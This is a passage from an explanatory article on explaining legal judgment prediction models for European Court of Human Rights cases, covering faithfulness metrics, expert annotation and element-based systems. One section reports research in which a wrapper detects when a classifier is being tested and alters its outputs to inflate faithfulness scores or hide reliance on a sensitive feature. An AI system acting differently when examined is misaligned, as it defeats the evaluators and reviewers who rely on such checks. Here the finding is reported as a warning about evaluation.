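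L(singularity) = γ × (1/A) Σ [yₐ(pₐʳ − pₐ + h) + (1 − yₐ)(pₐ − pₐʳ + h)]

γ = 1 − cos(z, zʳ)

Here A is the number of articles, and yₐ is 1 if the applicant alleged article a and 0 if not. The model gives article a the probability pₐ from its own selection of facts and pₐʳ from the random selection. The loss pushes pₐ above pₐʳ for articles the applicant alleged and below it for the rest. The factor γ weakens the penalty when the two selections overlap. It is 1 if they share no facts and 0 if they are identical. If the model selected facts 1 and 4 and the random selection was facts 3 and 4, for example, γ is 0.5.

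The best model used sparsity and singularity without the comprehensiveness loss. Its total loss was

L = L(selected) + λₛ L(sparsity) + λᵣ [L(singularity) + L(random)]

where λₛ and λᵣ set the strength of each part. L(random) is the classification error from the random selection. It makes the model learn to classify from random selections as well, so that they offer real competition.

Penalizing scattered selections had helped earlier models that select words, but it did not help when the model selected paragraphs, probably because each paragraph of an ECtHR facts section makes sense alone.

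The test results below are micro-F1 scores, which pool the decisions for all articles, so common articles count for more:

| Basis of the prediction | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All paragraphs, in a model with no mask | 73.7 |
| The paragraphs that the best model selected | 70.5 |
| The paragraphs that it did not select | 55.9 |
| Random guessing | 30.8 |

The model selected about 31% of the paragraphs and lost only about three points. But predictions based on the rejected paragraphs were still far better than guessing, so the highlight contains far from all the useful evidence.

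Chalkidis and colleagues also compared the model's most confident selections with one expert's marks on 50 cases, taking as many paragraphs as the expert had marked. On average, the expert had marked 53.6% of the model's selections, against 35.1% for random selection. A version trained to imitate the silver rationales reached 51.4%, but results varied too much between training runs to tell which version is better.

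The researchers caution that the model mixes information between paragraphs before it selects any, so a selected paragraph probably carries traces of the others. In the phone case, the numbers that represent fact 4 might include some information about the "central station" in fact 1. A reviewer who saw only fact 4 highlighted would reasonably assume that the station had not affected the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues call a model faithful by construction if it selects text and passes only that text to the classifier, but this model does not fully separate the two steps.

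Selection can hide a model's reasons even without such leaks. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, give the example of a selector that picks a full stop when the answer is positive and a comma when it is negative. The classifier uses only the punctuation mark, but the selector has already determined the answer. This would be much harder to notice if the selector picked paragraphs. It could predict robbery from the station and then pass the classifier fact 4, which would look like a good reason.

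### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung and colleagues popularised two tests of a highlighted rationale, though they called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question. Sufficiency measures how well the prediction holds when the classifier sees only the rationale. Comprehensiveness measures how much the classifier's confidence falls when the rationale is removed. Chalkidis and colleagues report both as falls in probability, of 0.04 with only the selected paragraphs and 0.20 without them. Confusingly, a faithful rationale scored this way has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness, because a small fall means the rationale alone nearly preserves the prediction.

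Chrysostomou and Aletras, like Namazov and colleagues, use normalised forms of both measures, in which higher scores are better. Let p(x) be the classifier's confidence in its prediction on the full text, p(R) its confidence on the rationale alone, and p(x without R) its confidence on the text without the rationale. ∅ is an empty text.

Suff(R) = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(R))

NormSuff(R) = (Suff(R) − Suff(∅)) / (1 − Suff(∅))

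Comp(R) = max(0, p(x) − p(x without R))

NormComp(R) = Comp(R) / (1 − Suff(∅))

Suppose a method highlights facts 3 and 4 of the phone case, and the classifier gives these probabilities of robbery:

| Input | Confidence in robbery |
|---|---|
| All six facts | 0.90 |
| Facts 3 and 4 only | 0.80 |
| Facts 1, 2, 5 and 6 only | 0.60 |
| Empty text | 0.50 |

Then:

- Suff(R) = 1 − (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.90
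- Suff(∅) = 1 − (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.60
- NormSuff(R) = (0.90 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.75
- Comp(R) = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30
- NormComp(R) = 0.30 / (1 − 0.60) = 0.75

The full text raises the classifier's confidence by 0.40 over its confidence with no text. The rationale alone raises it by three quarters of that (0.30), and removing the rationale from the full text lowers it by the same amount.

The two scores can differ. If either fact 4 or fact 5 were enough for the classifier to predict robbery, highlighting fact 4 alone would give a sufficiency of 1 and a comprehensiveness of 0. If the classifier instead predicted robbery only when two facts appeared together, say the taking and the push, the same highlight would give a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 1, because fact 4 would not produce the prediction by itself but removing it would change the prediction. This second pattern matters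 in law because an offence requires all its elements, and a highlight that covers only one of them can still have a high comprehensiveness score.

Two scores of 0.75 are reasonable evidence that facts 3 and 4 moved this classifier towards robbery in this case, but not that the push was deliberate or legally relevant. If the method had highlighted "central station" and produced the same four probabilities, the scores would have been identical. The scores also don't show how the classifier used the words. A highlight of fact 5 could score well because the classifier reacted to "push" and ignored "accidental".

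### Why a high score can mislead

Even the limited conclusion that the highlighted words affected the classifier's prediction needs care, because the easiest way to get a high score is to highlight more. Highlighting all six facts gives a perfect 1 on both normalised measures but gives the reviewer no useful information, so a score means little without the rationale's length.

Normalisation creates another difficulty if the classifier assigns a high probability to one outcome even on an empty text. Suppose the probability of robbery on an empty text were 0.85 instead of 0.50, with the other figures unchanged. The formulas would then give a sufficiency of −1 and a comprehensiveness of 6, which are hard to interpret as shares. A classifier trained mostly on ECtHR cases in which the court found a violation could easily have this bias.

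A more basic problem is that the tests use texts unlike anything in the training data. Without facts 3 and 4, for example, the phone case contains a denial of a push that is not mentioned anywhere else. The classifier's confidence might fall because it relied on the missing facts or because the remaining text is odd, and it is impossible to tell which from the score.

Hsia and colleagues showed how far someone could exploit this. They wrapped a classifier of film reviews in a second program that detected whether its input was a full review, a highlight or the leftovers. For full reviews, it returned the original prediction. For highlights, it returned that prediction with complete confidence, and for leftovers it gave that prediction no confidence. Neither the highlights nor the classifier's accuracy on full reviews changed, but the comprehensiveness of highlights based on attention rose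 from 0.18 to 0.89. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, while LIME, the best ordinary method they tested on those reviews, scored 0.38 without the wrapper.

A court that bought a predictor because of its faithfulness scores would need access to the model to run the tests itself. Hsia and colleagues also cite earlier research in which a similar wrapper hid a classifier's use of a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP. Those methods also rely on altered inputs, so a biased system could appear unbiased whenever someone examined it.

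One remedy is to include randomly masked texts in the training data, so that the classifier has seen such inputs before. The singularity loss gives the model of Chalkidis and colleagues some of this benefit, because the model learns to classify from random selections of paragraphs.

Some methods also have an advantage because they resemble the test. In Brinner and Zarrieß's experiment on film reviews, Shapley sampling beat every other method on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. This did not surprise them, because Shapley sampling scores words by adding them and observing the output, much as the measures do. ISR chooses the highlight whose removal changes the output most, which is nearly the definition of comprehensiveness. Its having the highest comprehensiveness on all four of Chrysostomou and Aletras's datasets is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness than it appears.

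Different measures can also rank the same methods differently. In the ECtHR experiments of Namazov and colleagues, highlights based on attention had a normalised sufficiency of 0.26, barely above the 0.25 for random highlights. Yet when the classifier was given only those highlights, its F1 score was 0.73, the best of any method and close to the 0.77 it reached on full texts. This is probably because F1 changes only when a predicted label changes, while sufficiency also depends on the classifier's confidence. For example, a fall in the probability of a violation from 0.99 to 0.55 would change sufficiency but leave the label, and therefore F1, the same.

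Namazov and colleagues also used a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, which deals with both length and unfamiliar inputs. It works like this:

1. Use one method to score every word in the training and test cases.
2. Mask the same percentage of top-scoring words in each case.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked cases and measure its performance.
4. Repeat with higher percentages, and then with other methods.

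If a method finds the words that matter, removing only a few of them should sharply reduce performance. The same share of the text is removed for every method, and the new classifier has been trained on masked cases, so masked text is no longer unfamiliar input. Attention did best on this test, and ISR beat MaRC, although MaRC had scored higher than ISR on both normalised measures.

ROAR has a serious weakness of its own. As Hsia and colleagues point out, the retrained classifier is no longer the one that needed explaining. In the 2019 ECtHR data, for example, the original classifier used paragraph numbers as a shortcut and was almost useless without them. A classifier retrained without them did just as well from other clues, so ROAR would have rated the numbers as unimportant.

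## Do highlighted passages match the reasons lawyers would give?

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure only how a classifier responds to a passage, so a highlight can score well on both and still make no sense to a lawyer. Namazov and colleagues therefore also showed the highlights to legal experts, and the results were very different.

### An expert reads the highlights

The researchers chose ten ECtHR cases in which the Court had found a violation, five under Article 6 (fair trials) and five under Article 8 (private and family life). Expert A read the facts of each case, knowing the article and the outcome but not the Court's reasoning, and marked the passages that supported the outcome. Two extraction methods, MaRC and ISR, also produced highlights for each case. Expert B then assessed all 30 sets of highlights, seeing only the highlighted text. Neither expert knew the cases beforehand.

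Expert B had to decide whether each set of passages, taken together, supported the finding of a violation and whether it was enough to infer one without further information. Four legal experts had worked out the guidelines together on twelve pilot cases, because earlier research offered little advice on how to evaluate a legal rationale.

| Source of highlights | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | Cases failing both of Expert B's criteria |
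|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.45 | Not assessed |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |

MaRC had the best faithfulness scores of all the methods tested, yet its highlights usually gave Expert B no reason to find a violation.

The main problem was that many highlights were incomprehensible. They included "stated that, based", dates with no event attached, and clauses that stopped just before the important words. From *Malayevy v. Russia*, a dispute over a flat that ended in eviction proceedings, ISR extracted 25 fragments such as "agreement . 7 . on" and "in moscow . 9 . on 10". Expert B dismissed them as random words.

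However, all 25 fragments contain a full stop, and 14 contain a paragraph number. Paragraph numbers were a shortcut in the 2019 ECtHR data, but the new dataset leaves out the inadmissible cases that made them useful there. The highlights alone do not show whether the classifier has found another use for the numbers or the scoring methods favour words next to punctuation.

A more readable example comes from *Vassallo v. Hungary*, in which a father wanted Hungary to return his two children to Spain. Expert A marked the family's history and the sequence of court orders. MaRC and ISR both highlighted the opening sentence, which gives the father's complaint of an alleged failure to examine the matter swiftly. ISR also highlighted that the Hungarian Constitutional Court had "cancelled" something in February 2020, but the highlight ended before the text identified what. Unlike the opening sentence,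 the dates Expert A marked would help a reader judge whether the father's complaint was justified.

Expert A generally marked whole paragraphs or long continuous parts of them. There were 91 human passages, compared with 108 from ISR and 168 from MaRC. The human passages totalled 3,959 tokens, compared with 5,183 for MaRC. They also kept events in order, which is essential when a complaint under Article 6 concerns delay. The researchers describe the human rationales as far more sufficient, but do not report how many of them Expert B accepted.

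Ten cases and one assessor are not much evidence, and Expert B could probably tell which highlights came from software because those were in lower case with odd spacing. But several experts were similarly harsh in an earlier round, when they judged individual highlights from five other cases. They found that only 13 of 159 highlights from MaRC and 8 of 170 from ISR supported a violation. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR.

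The researchers could have made the highlights readable and more plausible by extending each one to a full sentence, but the highlights would have been less faithful if the classifier had ignored the added words. For example, if the classifier in the phone case reacted only to the word "pushed", highlighting all of fact 4 would wrongly suggest that it had also considered the owner's fall and bruised wrist.

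### Language models as judges

Expert assessment is slow and expensive. In the earlier round, each expert spent about an hour on each decision, and the whole expert study cost thousands of euros. Namazov and colleagues therefore tested whether language models could reproduce Expert B's verdicts. They gave three openly available models the text of the article and the highlights, sometimes adding Expert B's assessments of other cases as examples. The table shows each model's kappa with Expert B and, in brackets, the 95% confidence interval, which indicates how uncertain the estimate is:

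| Model | Support, no examples | Support, with examples | Sufficiency, no examples | Sufficiency, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (27B) | −0.23 (−0.55 to 0.10) | 0.15 (−0.13 to 0.42) | −0.03 (−0.35 to 0.31) | 0.20 (−0.15 to 0.53) |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.29 (−0.04 to 0.60) | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.35) | 0.40 (0.05 to 0.71) | 0.30 (0.00 to 0.60) |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.03 (−0.18 to 0.29) | 0.13 (−0.13 to 0.41) | 0.22 (−0.07 to 0.53) | 0.20 (−0.14 to 0.55) |

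Only one of the twelve intervals lies entirely above zero, the level expected by chance. The models sometimes agreed with each other much more than with the expert. When the examples included a polished version of Expert B's comments, Mixtral and Gemma had a kappa of 0.87 with each other on sufficiency, but only about 0.2 with Expert B. Taking a majority vote among several models would therefore not have fixed the low agreement with the expert.

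These models were old by 2026, but newer ones showed a similar pattern on a related task. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 write legal analyses of ECtHR cases on freedom of expression. Three senior law students and three other models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) graded how thorough each step was. The correlation between each model's grades and the students' average ranged from 0.16 to 0.33. The models agreed with each other more (alpha of 0.41) than the students did (0.09).

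This correlation is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. The students' grades were nearly all high and were within one point of each other 87% of the time. The correlation therefore depends on small differences that the students could not agree on, so no grader could have matched their average closely.

Other studies are more favourable. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts graded 50 answers to law questions, and so did a group of language models acting as one judge. The researchers compared each expert's grades with the average of the other two experts' grades, then compared the models' grades with the same average. The models came closer than the expert on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), Korean lawyers and language models checked whether an analysis covered each issue on a list and reached the right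 conclusion on it. Gemini and GPT models agreed well with the lawyers, but weaker open models did not. A list of issues probably makes the job much easier. Expert B had no such list and had to decide whether a set of fragments could establish a violation.

### Lawyers disagree with each other

Comparing a highlight with one expert's marks assumes that another expert would have marked much the same text. Researchers often leave this untested. According to *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), many studies of legal texts use only one annotator or do not report agreement between annotators.

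Xu and colleagues built a dataset called RAVE to measure the disagreement. Their two experts, both co-authors, specialise in human rights law. One had worked at the ECtHR as a case lawyer and the other as a trainee. They read the facts of 40 cases, which yielded 76 pairs of a case and an article allegedly violated. For each pair, they predicted whether the Court had found a violation and marked the words that supported their prediction. The researchers withheld the outcome because an expert who disagrees with a ruling may struggle to explain it.

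The experts had practised on ten other cases and helped to refine the guidelines, but their kappa still averaged only 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. It was above 0.4 for 13 of the 76 pairs. Some of the disagreement reflects the strict measure, which compares individual words. If a facts section describes the same event twice and each expert marks a different description, their choices count as disagreement.

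To find out when the experts disagreed most, the researchers compared groups of pairs:

| Condition | Mean kappa if true | Mean kappa if false | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Court's database omitted the allegation | 0.09 | 0.28 | < 0.001 |
| The allegation concerned Article 6 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.020 |
| The judges' vote was split | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.002 |
| The experts predicted different outcomes | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.038 |
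| The Court had listed it as a key case | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.856 |
| The experts differed in familiarity with the case | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.651 |

Missing information about the allegations lowered agreement between the experts the most. The Court's database mainly records an applicant's principal allegations, so the researchers added the subsidiary ones by hand. But they did not tell the experts which allegations were subsidiary, and the experts said that knowing this would have changed how they read the case. Article 6 was similarly difficult because it contains several separate rights, and the experts knew only that the applicant had invoked the article. Agreement also tended to be lower for longer cases, with a correlation of −0.27 between kappa and the number of paragraphs.

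Xu and colleagues conclude that the experts disagreed mainly because the task left the legal question too vague. If so, better instructions would help. Two lawyers might mark quite different passages if asked which facts in the phone case support robbery, but they would probably agree more if asked which facts show that the push was deliberate.

Surprisingly, the experts agreed more when the judges had disagreed. The researchers suggest that the law may have become settled since those judgments. Alternatively, the judges may have been arguing over a few facts that everyone recognised as decisive. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) found split votes in only about 7% of 17,604 pairs of a case and an alleged article.

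This could also explain why experts who predicted different outcomes agreed more about the relevant facts. The experts told the researchers that they might have chosen the same facts but interpreted them differently. In the phone case, a lawyer who believed the accused and one who did not would both mark the push in fact 4 and the denial in fact 5. A model's highlights could therefore match a lawyer's marks perfectly even when the model and the lawyer reach opposite results.

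This finding is uncertain, though, because the paper is inconsistent about its direction. By the paper's definition of the variable, kappa was higher for experts who made the same prediction, but according to its discussion, kappa was higher for those who made different ones. The experts' comments fit the discussion, but if the definition is right, the result is reversed. The p-value of 0.038 is also weak evidence because it comes from one of seven comparisons.

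Lawyers may agree more readily about a finished explanation than about how to mark up a case themselves. In *Vichara*, three practising advocates rated 100 written explanations for clarity, usefulness and the link between facts and outcome. Their agreement was 0.63 to 0.70 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures chance-corrected agreement among more than two raters. But this is not a general rule, because the law students who graded GPT-5.4 also assessed finished text and their chance-corrected agreement was very low.

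### Are models further from lawyers than lawyers are from each other?

Xu and colleagues also compared the experts with six classifiers. They used integrated gradients to score how much each word contributed to a prediction, and counted words above a threshold as marked. The classifiers' agreement with the first expert was a kappa of 0.11 to 0.12, and with the second 0.09 to 0.10, at most half the 0.24 between the experts.

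Three of the classifiers read only the facts and the list of alleged articles, while the other three also read the text of the article in question. Reading the article raised micro-F1 from about 66 to 74, but agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, rose by no more than 0.004. The researchers warn that the models might be right for the wrong reasons. However, on the harder question of whether the Court had found an alleged violation, reading the article raised macro-F1 only from about 58 to 61, so a big change in agreement was perhaps never likely.

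Agreement between experts is a fairer target for a model than an exact match with one expert's marks, because a second expert would not reproduce those marks either. These models fell well short of that agreement. The reported standard errors are between 0.03 and 0.04, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

The comparison still favours the experts in two ways. They had worked together on the guidelines, whereas the models had learned only from outcomes. The experts also marked continuous passages, while integrated gradients scores words individually. If an expert marked a whole sentence about a beating and the model relied on the word "beaten", kappa would be low even though both selections concerned the same fact. Two experts are also too few to establish how much lawyers in general disagree, since a third might have agreed with the first two no better than the models did.

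Other evidence suggests that a model can agree with a lawyer as much as lawyers agree with each other. Chalkidis and colleagues' paragraph-selection model matched 53.6% of one expert's choices, against 35.1% for random selection. With kappa's correction for chance, this is (53.6 − 35.1) / (100 − 35.1), or about 0.29, slightly above the figure for the two RAVE experts. But matching paragraphs is easier than matching words, and the model predicted what applicants alleged, not whether they were right. The evidence that models agree with lawyers less than lawyers agree with each other is therefore limited to predicting violations, and it comes from one pair of experts and one explanation method.

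GPT-5.4, a recent language model, did fairly well at finding the facts that the Court discussed. Raina and colleagues compared the paragraphs it cited with those the Court cited in its assessment. Of the Court's cited paragraphs that were available to the model, it cited 81% to 86%. But it cited about 21 paragraphs per case, against the Court's 13, and its F1 score was only 0.51 to 0.53. Citing more paragraphs makes it easier to include the right ones, and the researchers give no random baseline, so it is hard to say how impressive the result is. The citations are also part of a written analysis, so they do not establish which facts produced the prediction.

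### Is the model at fault, or the explanation?

A good explanation should sometimes differ from the one a lawyer would give. If the classifier in the phone case relied on "central station", a faithful method has to highlight those words, even if they matter little in law. A poor match with the lawyer's reasons would then be evidence of a bad classifier.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* argues that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Human highlights also show how someone should reach the correct answer, but an explanation method has to work for wrong predictions too.

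*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* used adversarial training to change the classifiers but kept the explanation method the same. This brought the classifiers closer to the expert on tasks other than predicting violated articles. The match rose from 39.1% to 44.8% for predicting allegations, and from 29.7% to 34.5% in the test cases from the 2019 data, where random choice would score 28.2%. These gains came from changing the classifiers, so the original classifiers were at least partly responsible for the poor match.

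The important words were also less scattered after the training against shortcuts and tended to form continuous passages. The researchers think the earlier classifier had relied on single distracting words. This may be relevant to the fragments that Expert B rejected, since a classifier that relies on isolated words would produce broken highlights even if the extraction method worked perfectly.

The opposite experiment keeps the classifier and changes the explanation method. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, did this with 101 Indian appeals in which law students had marked the important segments. Their new method looks at a system's predictions for many cases and fits a simple model that guesses those predictions from the words, with some words left out at random. A word scores highly if knowing that it is in the text should greatly change the guess. They measured how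 well each method ranked the marked segments above the unmarked ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance:

| Method | Match with the students' marks |
|---|---|
| Rule of Thumb | 0.77 |
| SHAP | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 |
| LIME | 0.62 |
| Random scores | 0.47 |

All the methods explained the same predictions, so the differences in their results must come from the methods. A low match with lawyers' reasons can therefore result from the explanation method as well as the classifier.

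These scores provide little evidence about predicting cases from facts. The texts contained the court's own reasoning, including sentences beginning "In our opinion", so a method could score well by finding the passage where the judge announced a conclusion. The researchers also removed every case that the classifier got wrong, because the students had explained the real outcome. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it excluded the cases in which a faithful explanation should differ most from a lawyer's. Rawal and colleagues say that a closer match with the students does not necessarily mean a better explanation.

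In the study with Expert B, MaRC's high faithfulness scores suggest that the highlighted fragments influenced the classifier, which would make the classifier largely responsible for the mismatch. But MaRC searches for highlights that score well on almost the same measures, and it ranked below ISR in the remove-and-retrain test. Both the classifier and MaRC could easily have contributed.

Giving a classifier only the passages the lawyer marked tests it against the lawyer's reasons without any explanation method. A classifier that relied on the station would become much less confident of robbery if given only facts 3, 4 and 5. The drop would suggest that its prediction depended on something the lawyer considered irrelevant, although shortening the text might also lower its confidence. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), which applied this kind of test to six datasets, warns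 that both human rationales and automatic measures can fail to work as intended.

The right remedy for a poor match depends on its cause. Training a classifier to use the facts that lawyers consider relevant can improve the basis of its predictions. Choosing an explanation method because its highlights look right to lawyers leaves the predictions unchanged and could hide the classifier's reliance on a shortcut. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue because it pushes the system to persuade people instead of informing them. A court comparing two products should therefore prefer the one with more convincing highlights only if there is also evidence that its classifier used the highlighted facts.

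## What does a legal justification contain that a highlighted passage lacks?

In the phone case, a highlight that was both faithful and convincing to lawyers might explain the robbery prediction with "took the phone" from fact 3 and "pushed" from fact 4, but no court could give those words as its reasons.

### The phone case argued in full

The six facts alone would not support a robbery conviction, so suppose the trial produced two more pieces of evidence. The owner testified that she had not let him take the phone. Footage from a station camera showed that she caught his sleeve as he walked off with it, and that he then turned round, stood still and pushed her away with both hands.

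A justification would start from the legal definition of robbery and go through its elements:

| Element | Facts and evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| He took someone else's property | Facts 2 and 3; the police found the phone in his coat (fact 6) | Met |
| He acted dishonestly | Her testimony that she had not let him take it; he still had it an hour later | Met |
| He used force on someone | Fact 4; he admits the push in fact 5 | Met |
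| The force was deliberate | The recording | Met, if the court rejects his account |
| He used it to take the phone or get away with it | The recording shows that the push broke her hold on his sleeve | Met |

Next, it would have to address the accused's account. He told the police that he slipped as he turned to leave, but the recording shows him steady on his feet and facing the owner when he pushed her, which is a ground for rejecting his account. Finally, it would explain why theft alone does not fit. Theft would be the right charge if the push had been accidental or unrelated to the phone, but he pushed her to escape with the phone.

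Without the recording, the fourth element fails and the court can convict only of theft. But the highlight stays the same, because "took the phone" and "pushed" appear in both versions of the case. A reader therefore can't tell from it whether a conviction for robbery is sound.

The highlight leaves out the rule, the element each fact is supposed to satisfy, and the connection between the taking and the push. It also leaves out the denial and the standard of proof.

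Some of what matters is not in the text. The original six facts leave robbery in doubt because they include no witness or recording. Dishonesty also depends partly on the absence of any statement that the owner lent him the phone. Highlighting methods can only select words that are present, so they cannot point to either omission. A reviewer can still test for one by adding the missing fact. If the classifier's probability of robbery stays at 0.85 after someone inserts "she had told him he could borrow it", the classifier does not account for permission. But the reviewer has to know the law well enough to think of that sentence.

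An explanation of the prediction covers why the software produced 0.85, while a justification covers why a court should convict the accused. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* makes a similar distinction between "introspection", which explains how a model reached its output, and "justification", such as the part of a judgment where the court states its views.

### Do classifiers learn legal concepts by themselves?

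If classifiers learned the elements of the law from thousands of judgments, better explanation methods might be enough to reveal them. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested whether classifiers had learned such elements from ECtHR cases. They used concept erasure, which alters the numbers that represent a case until a simple classifier can no longer tell from them whether a given legal concept is present. An outcome predictor that relied on the concept should then do worse. The researchers used concepts that people had annotated in earlier projects, including in 735 cases under Article 6. Erasing the concepts lowered the F1 score by at most 0.26 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant.

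The test removes only information that a linear classifier can detect, so the predictor might have held the concept in some other form. But the predictor also identified only 87 of the 842 allegations that the Court rejected, and it treated 580 as if the applicant had never made them. A grasp of the legal conditions should help most with rejected allegations, since a complaint often fails because something is missing.

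### Building the elements in

Researchers have therefore tried to build legal structure into the model. *Few-Shot Charge Prediction with Discriminative Legal Attributes* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2018) started with pairs of Chinese charges that an ordinary neural network tended to confuse, such as theft and robbery. Three master's students in criminal law defined ten attributes that distinguish such pairs, including violence, death and the purpose of making a profit. They marked each attribute as "yes", "no" or "not available" for each of 149 charges, in less than ten hours.

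The network has a separate attention layer for each attribute and predicts the attribute from that layer's summary of the facts. To predict the charge, it averages the ten summaries and joins the result to a general summary of the facts. Training minimises

L = L(charge) + α L(attributes)

where α sets how much the attributes count. The second term skips any attribute marked "not available" for the charge.

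On the smallest of three datasets, macro-F1 for charges with ten cases or fewer rose from 32.6 to 49.7. For charges with more than 100 cases, it rose only from 83.3 to 85.2, and overall accuracy was no better than that of a plain network. The larger gain on rare charges makes sense because a network can learn to recognize violence from common charges and apply that to rare ones.

The attributes explain less than they appear to. Hu and colleagues copied each case's attributes from its charge without reading the case to check for violence, so every robbery case counts as violent because the court called it robbery. The network also predicts the charge from the summaries, not from the yes-or-no answers, so it could answer "no" to violence and still predict robbery. And none of the ten attributes covers the disputed point in the phone case. One is whether there was violence and another is whether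 the crime was intentional, but an intentional theft followed by an accidental push might get "yes" to both.

In *Iteratively Questioning and Answering for Interpretable Legal Judgment Prediction*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2020) tied the result more closely to the answers. Their system, QAjudge, has three networks. One chooses questions from a fixed set, another answers them from the facts, and the last predicts the judgment from the answers. A reviewer can therefore see which answers led to the charge. Zhong and colleagues report that QAjudge performed about as well as other leading models, so the structure need not reduce accuracy much.

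QAjudge is trained to ask as few questions as possible. This suits prediction, where two answers may make robbery very likely. But a court has to establish every element, including those that are almost always present when the others are. If nearly everyone in the training data who took something and pushed someone had done so deliberately, QAjudge would gain little accuracy by asking about intention.

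Recent systems give this work to language models. *RLJP* (2025) describes one that receives the facts, the text of the law and a set of rules for a charge, then decides step by step whether the case meets the rules. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a system called JusticeAgent, which draws up a graph of the elements of the offence and assigns an agent, a language model with its own task and tools, to each element. The agent looks for evidence and marks the element as found or unestablished. Once every element is marked, a "judge" agent writes the judgment. The system returns the judgment for rewriting if the judgment relies on facts outside the graph or cites no finding for one of the elements.

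The "unestablished" label lets an explanation record what is missing. Given the original six facts of the phone case, a reviewer would see "deliberate force: unestablished", which no highlight could show.

Tu and colleagues tested JusticeAgent on 128 real criminal cases from a collection that covers 18 countries. The language model Qwen3.8-27B chose the right charge in 47.7% of cases alone and in 78.9% as part of JusticeAgent. JusticeAgent's score fell to 71.1% without the element graph and to 57.8% when written descriptions replaced the audio recordings. The second result suggests that any system given only a facts section may be missing evidence it needs to choose the right charge.

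Going element by element lets someone find the element that went wrong. That is a better argument for it than accuracy, since GPT-5.6 scored 89.1% with none of this structure. But Tu and colleagues scored the charges and outcomes, not the reasoning, so their results do not show how often the agents' findings on individual elements were correct.

Structure also helps when there are several defendants, because a highlighted passage does not show which defendant it counts against. Lyu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Defendant Legal Judgment Prediction via Hierarchical Reasoning*, collected 23,717 such cases from China and found that the defendants received different results in almost 90% of them. Their system first works out who assisted whom, then identifies each defendant's sentencing circumstances, such as a confession, and finally predicts each defendant's law article, charge and sentence.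 It outperformed every system they compared it with.

### Writing the rationale before the judgment

Another approach puts a written rationale between the facts and the prediction, where a judge could correct it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Interactivity and Interpretability*, did this with 89,768 Chinese criminal cases. They used keywords to extract two passages from each judgment, one giving the court's grounds for the charge and the other its grounds for the sentence. One model learned to write such passages from the facts, and a second learned to predict the judgment using them.

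| Basis of the prediction | Charge, micro-F1 | Charge, macro-F1 | Sentences within 25% of the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 94.4 | 76.7 | 26.4% |
| Facts and generated rationales | 95.2 | 79.9 | 33.2% |
| Facts and the court's own rationales | 99.2 | 93.1 | 49.0% |

The last row simulates a judge correcting the rationale. No judge took part; Wu and colleagues instead substituted the passages the real court had written. Those passages can reveal the charge the model is supposed to predict. In one of the paper's examples, the court's rationale ends by stating that the defendant's behaviour constituted the crime of fraud, so a judge who could write it would already have decided the charge.

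The sentencing result is more informative. In the fraud case, the generated rationale omitted the defendant's voluntary surrender, and the system predicted 42 months. With the court's rationale, which included the surrender, it predicted the correct 36 months. A judge could easily spot such an omission and would see its effect.

The design has an odd gap, though. The system predicts the law article from the facts alone, so correcting the rationale cannot change it. If a judge in the phone case changed "deliberately pushed" to "accidentally pushed", the charge might change to theft while the system still cited the article on robbery. (Whether generated reasons are any good as legal reasoning is a larger question.)

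### Answering the defence

A system can check every element and still accept the prosecution's version of events. Jeong and Lee (2026) argue in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* that the facts in written judgments make this more likely because they are largely prosecutors' narratives. Fact 4 of the phone case has the same problem, since "he pushed the owner" already sounds deliberate.

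*Beyond Guilt* (Zhang et al., 2024) was an earlier attempt to teach models to acquit. Its benchmark includes innocent defendants, and even the best existing models had F1 scores below 0.3 on it. Its method follows the criminal law of countries such as Germany in checking first whether the act meets the definition of an offence, then whether something such as self-defence justifies it, and finally whether the person is responsible for it. But the innocent cases were real cases rewritten to make the defendant innocent. When Jeong and Lee tested a model trained this way on real South Korean judgments, it predicted conviction for 83% of the defendants the courts had acquitted.

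Jeong and Lee kept the three steps and added a defence lawyer. At each step, a language model gives a provisional ruling. The same model, now under instructions to act for the defence, looks for reasonable doubt, and the model then rules again in the light of that argument. An acquittal at any step ends the case. These are the results for a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Test cases | System | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted |
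|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, with rewritten innocent cases | Elements and three steps | 53.2% | 3.9% |
| | With defence lawyer | 10.7% | 33.9% |
| Korean, with real acquittals | Elements and three steps | 84.5% | 10.0% |
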